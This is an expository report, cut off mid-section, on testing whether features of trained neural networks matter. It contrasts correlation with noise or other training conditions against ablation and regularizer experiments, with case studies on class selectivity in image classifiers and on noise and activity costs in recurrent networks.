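# Inferring the functional importance of network features from their correlation with operating conditions

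## The inference and how it can be tested

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a number. Training adjusts the weights until the network does a task well. Nobody designs the resulting arrangement, so researchers have to measure a trained network to learn how it works, much as neuroscientists measure brains. One common method is to train networks under several settings, such as different levels of random noise in the units, and look for properties that change between settings. A property that becomes more common as the noise increases may help a network cope with noise, but the correlation alone does not show that it does.

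This conclusion can be wrong, because a property can spread under noise without doing anything for the network, and a property that barely changes can be essential. To test whether a property matters, researchers have to remove it and observe the effect. There are several ways to remove it, and they do not always give the same result.

In this report, a *unit* is a single neuron, a channel (one filter's output in an image network) or an attention head (a component of a language model that moves information between words). An *aggregate feature* is one number that summarises a whole network or a large group of its units, such as average activity or modularity (the degree to which a network's connections fall into separate clusters). A *condition* is a setting under which researchers train or run networks, such as the noise level, the difficulty of the task or the size of the penalty on activity.

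### From a correlation to a claim about usefulness

Researchers train networks under several conditions, measure the same aggregate feature in every network, and correlate the feature with the condition. They then infer that the feature is useful in the conditions where it is common.

Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of correlation on a large scale in *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*. Their networks had 50 neurons with recurrent connections, through which the neurons feed back into one another over time. Each network saw a colour and then a shape, and had to say whether that combination earned a reward. The shape could also be thick or thin, but this never affected the reward. The researchers trained networks over a grid of noise levels and penalties on firing, then checked whether a simple weighted sum of the neurons' activity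 could recover the irrelevant width. This worked reliably only when noise and penalty were both low. The networks could perform well at nearly all settings, except where noise and penalty were both high.

Because the experimenters set the noise, the grid shows that more noise in training causes networks to carry less width information. It does not show whether carrying less width information improves performance, so the grid alone cannot establish that discarding irrelevant information helps a network under noise. That may still be true, and Stroud and colleagues did not rely on the correlation alone. They also derived from a simplified model how noise and firing costs should affect the coding of each stimulus.

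The usual argument for this inference is that training changes weights in whatever direction lowers the error, so it would not produce more of a feature under noise unless that feature lowered the error under noise. This argument has some force, but training adjusts individual weights and affects most aggregate features only indirectly. Many different arrangements can also do a task equally well, in which case the error does little to determine which one training produces.

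Training may also minimise something besides the error. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* compares model networks optimised for accuracy alone with networks optimised for both accuracy and low energy use. Both kinds tracked their target signals about equally well, but the networks optimised for accuracy alone had lower noise and weaker inhibition. The stronger inhibition in the other networks had no visible benefit for accuracy, but it may have helped considerably if performance includes energy use. Any claim that a feature is useful therefore needs to specify how performance is measured.

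### Importance as a difference, and the problem of "without"

The *functional importance* of a feature is how much performance under a stated condition depends on it:

importance of F under c = (performance with F, under c) − (performance without F, under c)

The difficult part is finding out how the network would perform without the feature. The most direct approach is *ablation*, also called a lesion, which means silencing a unit, a group of units or a connection and measuring how performance changes. The method comes from neuroscience but suits artificial networks better. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that silencing single neurons in a living brain is technically hard, whereas researchers can silence any unit in an artificial network and record how every other unit responds.

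Silencing a unit means replacing its output with another number, because the units downstream still need an input. The simplest replacement is zero. *Mean ablation* uses the unit's average output over a set of inputs, and *resample ablation* uses its output on another, randomly chosen input. The choice can change the result by a large factor. For example, if a unit's output is normally around 5, the rest of the network may never have received a zero from it during training, and may produce meaningless output when it does.

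Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, split the damage from ablating a unit into two parts. *Deletion* is the loss of whatever information the unit carried about the current input, which is what researchers want to measure. *Spoofing* is the harm the replacement value itself does when it makes the network treat the input as a different one or puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces the unit. A constant carries no information about the input, so deletion is complete, and any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must be spoofing.

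One test used GPT-2-small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". For the median component, the drop in performance under the best constant was 11.1% of the drop under zero ablation, 17.7% of the drop under resampling and 33.0% of the drop under mean ablation. The best constant gives the smallest drop by construction, but the size of the difference is surprising. On this account, close to nine tenths of the drop that zero ablation measured for a typical component came from the zero itself disrupting the model.

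The ablation method also affects how components rank. Li and Janson compared rankings against those from *counterfactual ablation*, which replaces a unit's output with its output on a similar input, here the same sentence with different names. Because the similar input keeps most of the context, this reduces spoofing, but somebody has to construct suitable inputs for every new task, and the replacement value can carry some information about the original. Zero ablation agreed only moderately with the counterfactual ranking (a rank correlation of 0.590), compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for the best constant. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that when zero ablation was used to cut a model down to the parts a task needs, more components had to be kept to maintain good performance.

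Li and Janson score the ablated model against the intact model's predictions rather than the right answers, so an ablation that corrects a mistake still counts as damage. This is sensible for explaining what a model does, but it differs from measuring importance for doing the task well. This difference matters when comparing studies.

Aggregate features such as modularity pose a further problem because they are not located in a single unit that a researcher could silence. A researcher can instead ablate the units that score highest on the feature, cut the connections that produce it, or raise or lower its value by some other means. Each of these interventions also changes other things, so attributing the measured change in performance to the feature requires further argument.

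### Removal before training

Ablation in a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn a feature in the first place, whatever replacement value is used. As Leavitt and Morcos (2020) observe in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, it shows only what happens when a unit is removed from a network that has learned to depend on it. They instead added a term to the training objective that penalised class selectivity, the tendency of a unit to respond more to one category of image than to the others, so that the networks had to learn solutions with less of it.

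*Removal before training* means training a network that never had the feature, or had much less of it, and comparing its performance with that of an ordinary network. This test is even simpler when the features are connections. In *Partially recurrent neural networks maximize performance and minimize wiring*, Ghosh and Goodman (2025) took a small network with seven optional pathways and trained all 128 (2⁷) combinations of present and absent pathways.

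Ablating a feature after training and removing it before training test different things, and all four combinations of results are possible. If ablation greatly reduces performance but removal before training does not, the finished network relies on the feature, but the task does not require it, since another solution was available. The opposite result is more surprising, but it can occur if the feature mattered mainly during learning or if the finished network holds several copies of it.

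Leavitt and Morcos warn that when several neurons carry the same critical property, ablating any one of them has almost no effect, so the property looks unimportant. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found such redundancy in image networks, where it gave some protection against damage. They also retrained damaged networks to see how well they recovered, a test that falls between the two kinds of removal. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, later concluded that no single indicator was enough to establish a neuron's importance, whether the strength of its activity, its selectivity or the effect of ablating it. These problems have led to interest in more demanding methods, such as ablating units in combination to obtain Shapley values (a unit's average effect over all orders of adding the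 units) and tracing each unit's contribution, its signed share of the output.

### Three invented features

Importance can change with the condition, and the inference from correlation is usually a claim about that change. "Selectivity helps under noise" means that losing selectivity hurts more when there is more noise. The quantity to measure is the *feature-by-condition interaction*, the change in a feature's ablation cost from one condition to another:

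interaction = (ablation cost under condition 2) − (ablation cost under condition 1)

An invented example shows how much a feature's functional importance can differ from what its correlation with operating conditions suggests. Suppose researchers train networks at low, middle and high noise, with equal steps between the levels, and measure three features on a scale from 0 to 1. They then ablate each feature at each level and record the drop in accuracy.

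| Feature | Use at low, middle, high noise | Cost of removal at low, middle, high noise | Correlation of use with noise | Interaction, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.60, 0.62, 0.60 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.40 | 0 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.25 | 1 | 0.23 |

Judging by the correlations, A and C help with noise and B is irrelevant. But ablation shows that B matters most at high noise, forty times as much as A, and has the largest interaction. The inference from correlation is correct for C, but it can't distinguish C from A because their usage figures are identical.

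B could measure how much a network averages its input over the last few moments. The networks don't need to average at low noise, when a single moment of input is enough, but they do at high noise, when any single moment is useless. If they average by the same amount at every noise level, B stays constant while accuracy depends on it more as noise rises. A could be something like the overall size of the weights, if noise during training happened to increase it and accuracy did not depend on it.

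Each correlation is also based on only three points, so high values are easy to get. Usage of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 would still give a correlation of 0.93.

An interaction between ablation and noise can be misleading. A network that scores 0.60 on a task where guessing scores 0.50 can lose only 0.10 before it performs at chance, however much it depends on the feature. If accuracy falls as noise rises, the drop from ablation can shrink simply because there is less accuracy to lose, so researchers need to report the intact network's score next to the drop. Networks trained at low and high noise also differ, so a larger drop at high noise could come from the noise during the test or from how training shaped the network. Testing each network at both noise levels separates the two. The replacement value can also affect the result. A network trained on noisy signals may tolerate a zero better than one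 trained only on clean signals, and its accuracy will then drop less even if it depends on the feature just as much.

*Partial recurrence enables robust and efficient computation* studied over 25,000 networks on navigation tasks and found that the effect of each connection pathway depended on both the task and the rest of the circuit. Feedback connections made networks more robust to noise in some contexts but not in others.

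### Where the inference fails

Feature A is a *by-product*, meaning that training under the condition produces it but performance does not depend on it. By-products are plentiful because a network has a practically unlimited number of measurable features, and many of them follow from things already known. The essay *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* gives the mock example of "cosmicity", the resemblance of a brain to the universe. Both contain billions of nested, interacting elements, so brains score very high on it. The score would be highly significant against a weak null model, but this result would add nothing to what we know about how neurons are arranged. The essay estimates that reasoning of this kind has affected more than three thousand studies in network neuroscience over about a decade.

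The essay's remedy is to generate artificial data that match all the known features but are otherwise random, and to check whether the new feature still stands out. For trained networks, this might mean comparing a network's modularity with that of shuffled networks that have the same weights. This is a useful filter, but the essay notes that passing it shows only that a feature is not redundant with the known ones, not that it causes anything.

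A *common cause* is harder to spot. Suppose noise leads networks to average over time, which improves their performance and also happens to make their activity smoother. Smoothness will then rise with noise and correlate with accuracy across networks, so checking it against accuracy would wrongly suggest that smoothness itself helps. Only an intervention that changes smoothness without changing the averaging would reveal the mistake.

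A comparison across conditions also misses features that networks need equally in all of them. If a task requires memory at every noise level, every successful network will have memory, and the correlation between memory and noise will be about zero. B is a worse version of the same problem, because usage stays the same even though the need for the feature varies.

Finally, averages can hide differences between networks, or between the units within one. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) illustrates the problem with data from the 1930 United States census, comparing correlations among people with correlations among regions. Among individuals, being born abroad had a weak positive correlation with being illiterate (0.118). Across the nine census divisions, the correlation between the percentage born abroad and the percentage illiterate was negative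 (−0.619), probably because immigrants had mostly settled in parts of the country where literacy was high. The correlation between race and illiteracy stayed positive but rose from 0.203 among individuals to 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across the nine divisions.

Robinson explains that a region's percentages show how many people are foreign-born and how many are illiterate, but not how many are both, and many different overlaps fit the same two percentages. Inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among groups has since become known as the *ecological fallacy*.

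He also gave the exact relation between the two levels, which carries over to networks if networks take the place of people and conditions take the place of regions. Rearranged, it is

r = ηₓ · ηᵧ · rₑ + √(1 − ηₓ²) · √(1 − ηᵧ²) · r_w

Here r is the correlation between two properties across all the individual networks, rₑ is the correlation between the condition averages, and r_w is the typical correlation within a condition. Each η² is the share of a property's variance that lies between conditions. Suppose the condition averages of a feature and a performance measure are perfectly correlated (rₑ = 1), a quarter of the variance of each lies between conditions (η = 0.5), and networks with more of the feature perform slightly worse within each condition (r_w = −0.2). Then r = 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. A plot of the averages would show a straight line, even though the feature and performance are almost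 unrelated across individual networks and slightly negatively correlated within each condition.

When the second property is the noise level itself, it does not vary within a condition, so ηᵧ is 1 and the formula reduces to r = ηₓ · rₑ. Averaging the first property across the networks at each noise level before correlating therefore inflates the correlation, here from 0.5 to 1.

The smaller scale is not always the right one. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* argues that epidemiologists took Robinson's warning too far and came to treat associations among individuals as inherently truer. In networks, too, modularity exists only at the level of the group, and a unit with a redundant partner looks useless when tested alone. *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets* explains that researchers often resort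 to group data because they have no records linking each person's exposure to that person's outcome. This reason for relying on averages does not apply to someone who has trained a hundred networks, because they have every unit of each network on disk.

### What correlation is still good for

Correlations are still useful, mainly because they take less work than removing features. Once the networks are trained, measuring another feature takes little more than another pass over stored activity. Ablation requires a separate test for each feature in each condition, and removing a feature before training requires new networks. It would be infeasible to train new networks for every property a researcher might think of, since Ghosh and Goodman needed 6,400 networks, 50 for each of 128 designs, to examine just seven pathways on one task.

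Correlation also needs no intervention, so it avoids the problems of replacement values and spoofing, and it can be used where intervention is impossible. Stroud and colleagues could compare their networks with recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys learning the same task, because they only had to measure the same quantity in both, without lesioning either.

A correlation is most useful as a source of hypotheses to test. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, accept intuition as a starting point if it leads to a falsifiable claim. They work through a series of hypotheses about selective neurons. "Selective neurons are the foundation of network function" is too vague to test. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" is testable but weak, because such neurons could exist without mattering. A better version predicts that ablating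 selective neurons will lower accuracy. Their strongest version predicts that accuracy on images containing a feature should fall more when the ablated neuron is more selective for that feature. They pair it with a rival hypothesis that the information is spread across many neurons.

A finding that some feature rises with noise is near the weak end of that series. Researchers can strengthen it by testing for an interaction: removing the feature should hurt performance more at high noise than at low noise. In the invented example, a few ablations would confirm C and reject A. This approach would miss B, because B does not correlate with noise and so would not be chosen for testing. Researchers who screen features this way should therefore also ablate a few features that do not change with noise.

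## Class selectivity in image classifiers

An image classifier is a network that sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories, or *classes*, such as cats, ships and trucks. After training, many of its units respond more strongly to one class than to the others. Researchers have disagreed about whether these selective units matter. They have studied the question with all the methods described above, using correlations, ablations, and networks trained to be less selective.

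### Measuring how selective a unit is

Most of this work uses an index that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's highest mean activity on any class, and μ_rest is its mean activity on all the other classes. In a convolutional network, each unit has an activity value at every position across the image, so researchers first average these values.

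Suppose a unit has a mean activity of 6 on cats and 2 across the other nine classes. Its selectivity is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. Selectivity ranges from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. At 0.35, which is about the average in two of the networks discussed below, a unit's mean activity is roughly twice as high on its preferred class as on the rest.

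The index can score a unit too low or too high. Morcos and colleagues note that a unit with a little information about many classes scores low. For example, a unit that responds equally to five of ten classes and not to the other five scores only 0.38, even though its response rules out half the possible answers. Leavitt and Morcos give the example of a unit that responds to ten cat pictures and nothing else, which scores a perfect 1 even if the test set contains a thousand cats.

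Selective units attracted attention partly because people can understand them. Neuroscientists have long studied the brain by recording what single neurons respond to, and several Nobel Prizes have gone to such work. A well-known example in artificial networks was a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text expressed positive or negative sentiment. People naturally suppose that a network with a unit for cats uses it to recognise cats. Ordinary training also produces selective units without being designed to, which looks like evidence that they are useful.

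### Ablation in networks that memorise

Morcos and colleagues first asked why some networks do well on new images while others only memorise their training images. To force memorisation, they shuffled the labels of some of the training images, so that a picture of a ship might carry the label "frog". A network can only learn such labels by memorising them one by one. They did this with a small network for handwritten digits (the MNIST data set), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

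Morcos and colleagues then silenced units in random order and recorded accuracy on the training images as the silenced share grew. They set the silenced units to zero, which did less damage than setting them to their mean, whereas Li and Janson found the reverse in GPT-2-small. Accuracy started near 100% for every network, because all of them had learned their training labels, random or not, and it ended at chance. Networks trained on random labels lost accuracy after fewer units were silenced than networks trained on true labels, although a larger share of random labels did not always mean an earlier drop. Morcos and colleagues attribute this to memorising, which they say uses more of a network's capacity than learning a general pattern, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to hold necessary information.

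The relation also appeared among networks trained only on true labels. Of 200 such networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks trained with different settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. Networks that generalise well therefore seem to depend less on any small group of units.

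Experiments with batch normalisation connected these results to selectivity. This training technique rescales each unit's activity over a batch of images and usually helps networks generalise. Networks trained with it withstood ablation much better, and their units were much less selective. Selectivity may therefore be harmful, but the lower selectivity could also be a by-product, because batch normalisation changes a network in many ways.

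For a more direct test, Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting rise in error on new images. In the digit network, the rank correlation was 0.095, and ablating many of the highly selective units made almost no difference. In the CIFAR-10 network, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Depth could explain some of this negative correlation, because selectivity rises from the input towards the output while ablations do more damage near the input. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each layer, most of the negative relation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation.

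Morcos and colleagues concluded that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance and suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful. The ablations support the first claim better than the second. A small drop in performance after ablating a unit shows that the network can do without it, but not that the unit makes the network worse.

### Damage to single classes

Overall accuracy is an average over classes, so it can hide large losses in a few of them. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) also ablated single units but measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately. They used the convolutional networks AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 types of scene.

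One unit in an AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Silencing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Silencing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Even a drop that large in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, silencing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

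The worst drop among 365 classes could look large even if an ablation only changed the predictions for a few borderline images at random. As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues ablated random mixtures of units and found smaller worst-case drops than for real units. They also removed units one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a particular class. Removing the first five reduced accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing the first ten reduced it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

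Removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the worst-affected class. Selectivity also partly predicted which class that would be. Zhou and colleagues fitted a simple model to units from three networks and tested it on units from two others. Using only each unit's selectivity for every class, the model picked the worst-affected class 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. Leavitt and Morcos point out that the class that suffers is not always the one the unit prefers.

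The two sets of findings are compatible because they come from different measures of performance. The mix of test images is part of the operating condition, so the bed unit contributes 0.2 points on a test covering all 365 scenes and 15 points on a test of bedrooms only.

Studies have found similar effects outside image classification. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) examined a general-purpose audio model. Ablating 26 neurons specific to both classical music and jazz affected the classification of individual genres, while ablating random neurons had no effect. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) silenced 28 neurons in a language model, about 0.006% of the total. Silencing neurons with a much larger impact on examples from a target task than on random inputs reduced performance by 17.8%. Silencing the neurons with the largest average impact, or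 random neurons, caused negligible loss. Neither experiment tested removing neurons before training.

### Other signs of importance

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the results of Morcos and colleagues and asked what predicts a unit's importance if selectivity does not. One candidate is the size of a unit's weights. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights was the only attribute that predicted damage both to overall accuracy and to the worst-affected class. Meyes and colleagues found in 2019 that the distribution of a unit's incoming weights indicated its importance. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) studies individual weights rather than whole units. It ranks every weight in a network by size and tests how much accuracy each range of sizes accounts for, partly by ablating weights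 and then retraining.

The 2020 study in which Meyes and colleagues concluded that no single indicator is enough compared three of them directly. They trained one small network on each of three data sets: handwritten digits, handwritten Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. For every unit they recorded its activity, its selectivity and the effect of ablating it. To describe how concentrated the damage was, they applied the same type of index to accuracy:

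ablation effect selectivity = (Δ_max − Δ_rest) / (Δ_max + Δ_rest)

Here Δ_max is the largest change in any class's accuracy after the ablation, and Δ_rest is the average change across the other classes.

They then mapped all the units in a network, colouring them by each measure in turn. The units most selective for a class were not necessarily the most active on it. The index is a ratio, so a unit can respond much more to trousers than to other classes and still respond weakly to trousers. The maps of ablation effects showed different groups of units again, and in the clothing network, silencing certain units improved accuracy on one of the classes.

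This evidence is fairly weak because it comes mostly from comparing coloured maps by eye, and only one network was trained per data set. Meyes and colleagues also acknowledge that single-unit ablation cannot distinguish a unit that matters by itself from one that happens to lie on an important path through the network.

A unit's resemblance to something meaningful can mislead even when the task is not classification. Prokott and Fleming (2022), in *Identifying specular highlights*, trained a network to find highlights, the bright reflections on glossy surfaces, in computer-generated images. People can usually tell a highlight from a pale patch of paint, and earlier research suggests they do so partly by checking whether the bright spot fits the shape of the surface. The network's outputs correlated at 0.78 with people's average judgements at 720 selected points. Prokott and Fleming then searched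 for connections whose deletion would make the network more like people, and deleting them raised the correlation to as much as 0.83.

Prokott and Fleming compared the activity of this pruned network's units with 34 properties of the images and surfaces. Some units' activity closely resembled geometric properties, such as a surface's curvature and its angle to the light. But when they lesioned units, they found no evidence that these geometric units were more important than the others for reproducing human judgements.

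A second test makes it less likely that redundancy explains the null result. Prokott and Fleming rotated the highlights in the images so that they no longer fitted the surface, and the network still marked most of them as highlights. If the network had depended heavily on geometry, rotation should have made a large difference, however many units carried the information.

### Changing selectivity during training

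Ablating a selective unit is a poor test of whether selectivity itself matters. The ablation removes the whole unit, including any information unrelated to its preferred class, and in a network of 1,000 units it changes mean selectivity by at most about 0.001. Redundancy adds to the problem. Leavitt and Morcos report that *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) confirmed that selectivity looks unimportant when researchers ablate single units, but that its cumulative ablation experiments suggested selectivity is beneficial.

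The term that Leavitt and Morcos added to the training objective instead changes the mean selectivity of the whole network. A classifier normally learns by minimising a loss, a number that is high when it gives low probability to the correct class. The added term is called a *regularizer*:

loss = −Σ_c y_c · log(ŷ_c) − α · μ_SI

The first part is the usual loss. For each class c, y_c is 1 if c is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_c is the probability the network gives it. In the second part, μ_SI is mean selectivity, which they averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers:

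μ_SI = (1/L) Σ_l (1/U_l) Σ_u SI_u

L is the number of layers, U_l is the number of units in layer l, and SI_u is the selectivity index of unit u. Averaging within each layer first prevents the later layers, which have more units, from dominating the overall average. The average excludes the output layer because its units have to be selective for the network to give an answer.

The number α controls how selectivity affects the loss. When α is zero, training is normal. When it is positive, selectivity reduces the loss, so training produces more of it. When it is negative, selectivity adds to the loss. At α = −1, for example, lowering mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the selectivity term by 0.13, so the total loss falls as long as the classification loss rises by less than that. Training can adjust selectivity because the index is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how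 a small change in any weight would affect it.

Leavitt and Morcos trained three types of convolutional network: ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. They trained 20 copies at each setting from different random starting points.

| Network | Mean selectivity at α = 0 | Effect of lowering selectivity on accuracy | Effect of raising selectivity on accuracy |
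|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | Rises from 51.57% to 53.60% at a selectivity of 0.22; back to the normal level at 0.12 | Falls at the smallest setting tested, and to about 25% at α = 5 |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | No change when selectivity is 2.5 times lower; about 2 points lost when it is 20 times lower | About 5 points lost at α = 0.7 |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | About 0.5 points lost when selectivity is 5 times lower; about 1 point lost when it is 10 times lower | Falls at the smallest setting tested |

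For ResNet18, the functional importance of the selectivity between 0.22 and 0.35 is 51.57 − 53.60 = −2.03 points. The network learned this extra selectivity under ordinary training, and it made accuracy worse. This is much stronger evidence than the small accuracy losses from ablation. However, accuracy fell below its normal level once selectivity dropped below about 0.10, so some selectivity may be useful in this network, even if much less than it normally learns.

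Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether selectivity had instead been spread over combinations of units, where the index would not detect it. They searched each layer for the combinations with the highest possible selectivity and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty grew, although it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. For the networks trained for more selectivity, they checked whether accuracy had dropped because some units had stopped responding to any input, as happened in ResNet20. Switching to a type of unit that cannot stop responding in this way did not restore the lost accuracy.

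Many kinds of penalty help networks generalise, so an extra training term might also have an effect unrelated to selectivity. But the same term with the opposite sign reduced accuracy in all three networks, which would be hard to explain if any extra term helped.

The effect of lowering selectivity also depended on the layer. Lowering it only in the first three layers improved ResNet18 and made little difference to ResNet20. Lowering it only in the last three improved ResNet18 by less than half a point and made ResNet20 worse. This is consistent with Morcos and colleagues' earlier ablations, in which the negative relation between selectivity and importance came mostly from early layers.

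Leavitt and Morcos's method could work for other aggregate features that researchers can write as differentiable formulas. It can raise or lower the feature, and it shows the effects of different amounts of the feature rather than only comparing its presence with its absence. However, like other interventions on aggregate features, it also changes anything that varies with the feature.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos suggest that examining selectivity in single neurons may be "a red herring" for understanding how networks function. That seems too strong given Zhou and colleagues' results, because a unit's selectivity still gives some information about which classes the network will classify less accurately without it. The claim does seem right for a network's mean selectivity, which is a poor indicator of how well the network classifies ordinary images.

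Selectivity may still help networks learn. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that ablating class-selective neurons does more damage during the first epochs (passes through the training data) than later, and concludes that selectivity is important early in training. This is compatible with Leavitt and Morcos's results, because selective units could help a network learn faster without making it more accurate in the end. ResNet18 normally needed about 35 epochs to reach 95% of its best accuracy, but needed as many as 51 with α between −2 and 1.

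### When selectivity helps

All the accuracy figures for the regularizer so far come from unaltered images. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) used the same regularizer to test whether selectivity matters more when images are altered in either of two ways. *Natural corruptions*, such as blur or noise, degrade an image in ways that don't depend on the network. *Adversarial perturbations* are small changes to the pixels that an attacker calculates from the network's weights to make it give a wrong answer.

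Lower selectivity made networks more accurate on naturally corrupted images. ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images was 13.5% with normal training and 17% when training reduced selectivity (α = −2). Accuracy improved for all 15 types of corruption in ResNet18, for 14 of 15 in the larger ResNet50, and for 14 of 19 in ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. Raising selectivity either made no difference or reduced accuracy.

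These numbers allow an estimate of the feature-by-condition interaction. Lowering selectivity raised ResNet18's accuracy by at most 2 points on clean images and 3.5 points on corrupted ones, so selectivity reduced accuracy by about 1.5 points more under corruption, or possibly more. The estimate is rough because the clean and corrupted figures come from separate papers, but Leavitt and Morcos found similar results after controlling for differences in clean accuracy.

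Under adversarial perturbation, low-selectivity networks kept the advantage they had on clean images only when the perturbations were tiny. As the perturbations grew, the more selective networks became more accurate than the less selective ones under both attack methods tested. The pattern was less consistent for the most selective versions of ResNet20, which already performed badly on clean images. Overall selectivity can therefore help or harm the same type of network, depending on how the images have been altered.

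Leavitt and Morcos offer an explanation based on how changes spread through the network. In low-selectivity networks, a change to the image affected more independent patterns of activity, and units responded to small changes more consistently from one image to the next. The outputs of highly selective networks were also less sensitive to small changes in the input. Spreading a change over many units may dilute random damage, but it also gives an attacker more units to push in a chosen direction. This explanation is plausible, but these properties all varied together with selectivity. They did not change the number of activity patterns separately, so any of these properties could be the cause.

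Selectivity made no difference on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify. Leavitt and Morcos also caution that they studied only convolutional networks trained to classify images, so the results may not extend to other networks.

They also ran the reverse experiment, changing the training condition and measuring selectivity. Training on adversarially perturbed images raised mean selectivity, and stronger perturbations raised it more. AugMix makes networks more robust to corruption by training them on mixtures of altered copies of each image. It lowered mean selectivity slightly, about as much as setting α between −0.1 and −0.2.

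From these correlations alone, a researcher would infer that selectivity helps against adversarial perturbations and hurts under natural corruption. The regularizer experiments show that both inferences are correct. Selective units also appear by themselves in ordinary training, but in ResNet18 they don't help with ordinary images. In this case, how selectivity changed between training conditions was a better guide to its usefulness than the fact that networks normally learn it.

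## Noise, activity cost and time constants in recurrent networks

The units of a recurrent network pass their activity to one another at every time step, so a unit's activity depends partly on what the network received earlier. This gives the network a memory, which it needs for tasks such as recognising speech or comparing two pictures that appear one after the other. Khajehabdollahi, Zeraati and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent mechanisms for long timescales depend on training curriculum and affect performance*, updated each unit as follows:

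rᵢ(t) = f[(1 − 1/τᵢ) · rᵢ(t−1) + (1/τᵢ) · (Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · rⱼ(t−1) + wᵢ · S(t) + bᵢ)]

Here rᵢ(t) is the activity of unit i at step t, Wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit j, S(t) is the outside input, wᵢ is the weight on that input and bᵢ is a constant. The function f leaves positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The *time constant* τᵢ sets how slowly the unit's previous activity decays. From one step to the next, a unit keeps none of its previous activity at τ = 1 and 90% of it at τ = 10.

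### Irrelevant information under noise and activity cost

For the grid described earlier, Stroud and colleagues trained 250 networks, ten at each combination of five noise levels and five penalties on firing. Their networks followed a continuous-time version of the rule above, with a time constant of 50 milliseconds for every neuron and separate random noise of standard deviation σ in each. Training minimised

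loss = Σ H(t) + (λ/2) · Σ ‖r(t)‖²

The first sum is the classification error during the reward period at the end of each trial. The second is the sum of squared firing rates over the whole trial, weighted by λ. The noise σ ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, and λ from 0.0005 to 0.05.

Width was irrelevant throughout the task. Colour mattered in combination with the shape, which appeared half a second later, so a network could ignore colour until then. Stroud and colleagues used linear decoders (the weighted sums described earlier) to measure how well networks coded each feature, with chance accuracy at 0.5. Early colour was easy to decode when either σ or λ was at its lowest value, whereas width was easy to decode only when both were low. Width was not easier to decode than early colour at any setting.

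Since the grid provides only correlations, the evidence about performance comes from the simplified model, which is linear and has one relevant and one irrelevant stimulus. Its accuracy and energy use are

accuracy = Ψ(√(μ/2)), where μ = (γ²/2σ²) · (1 − α²β²/(4σ² + α²))

energy = constant + γ²/4 + α²/4

Ψ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0.5 towards 1 as its argument grows from zero. γ is the strength of the response to the relevant stimulus, α is the strength of the response to the irrelevant one, and β is the overlap between the two patterns of activity. The constant in the energy formula includes the noise.

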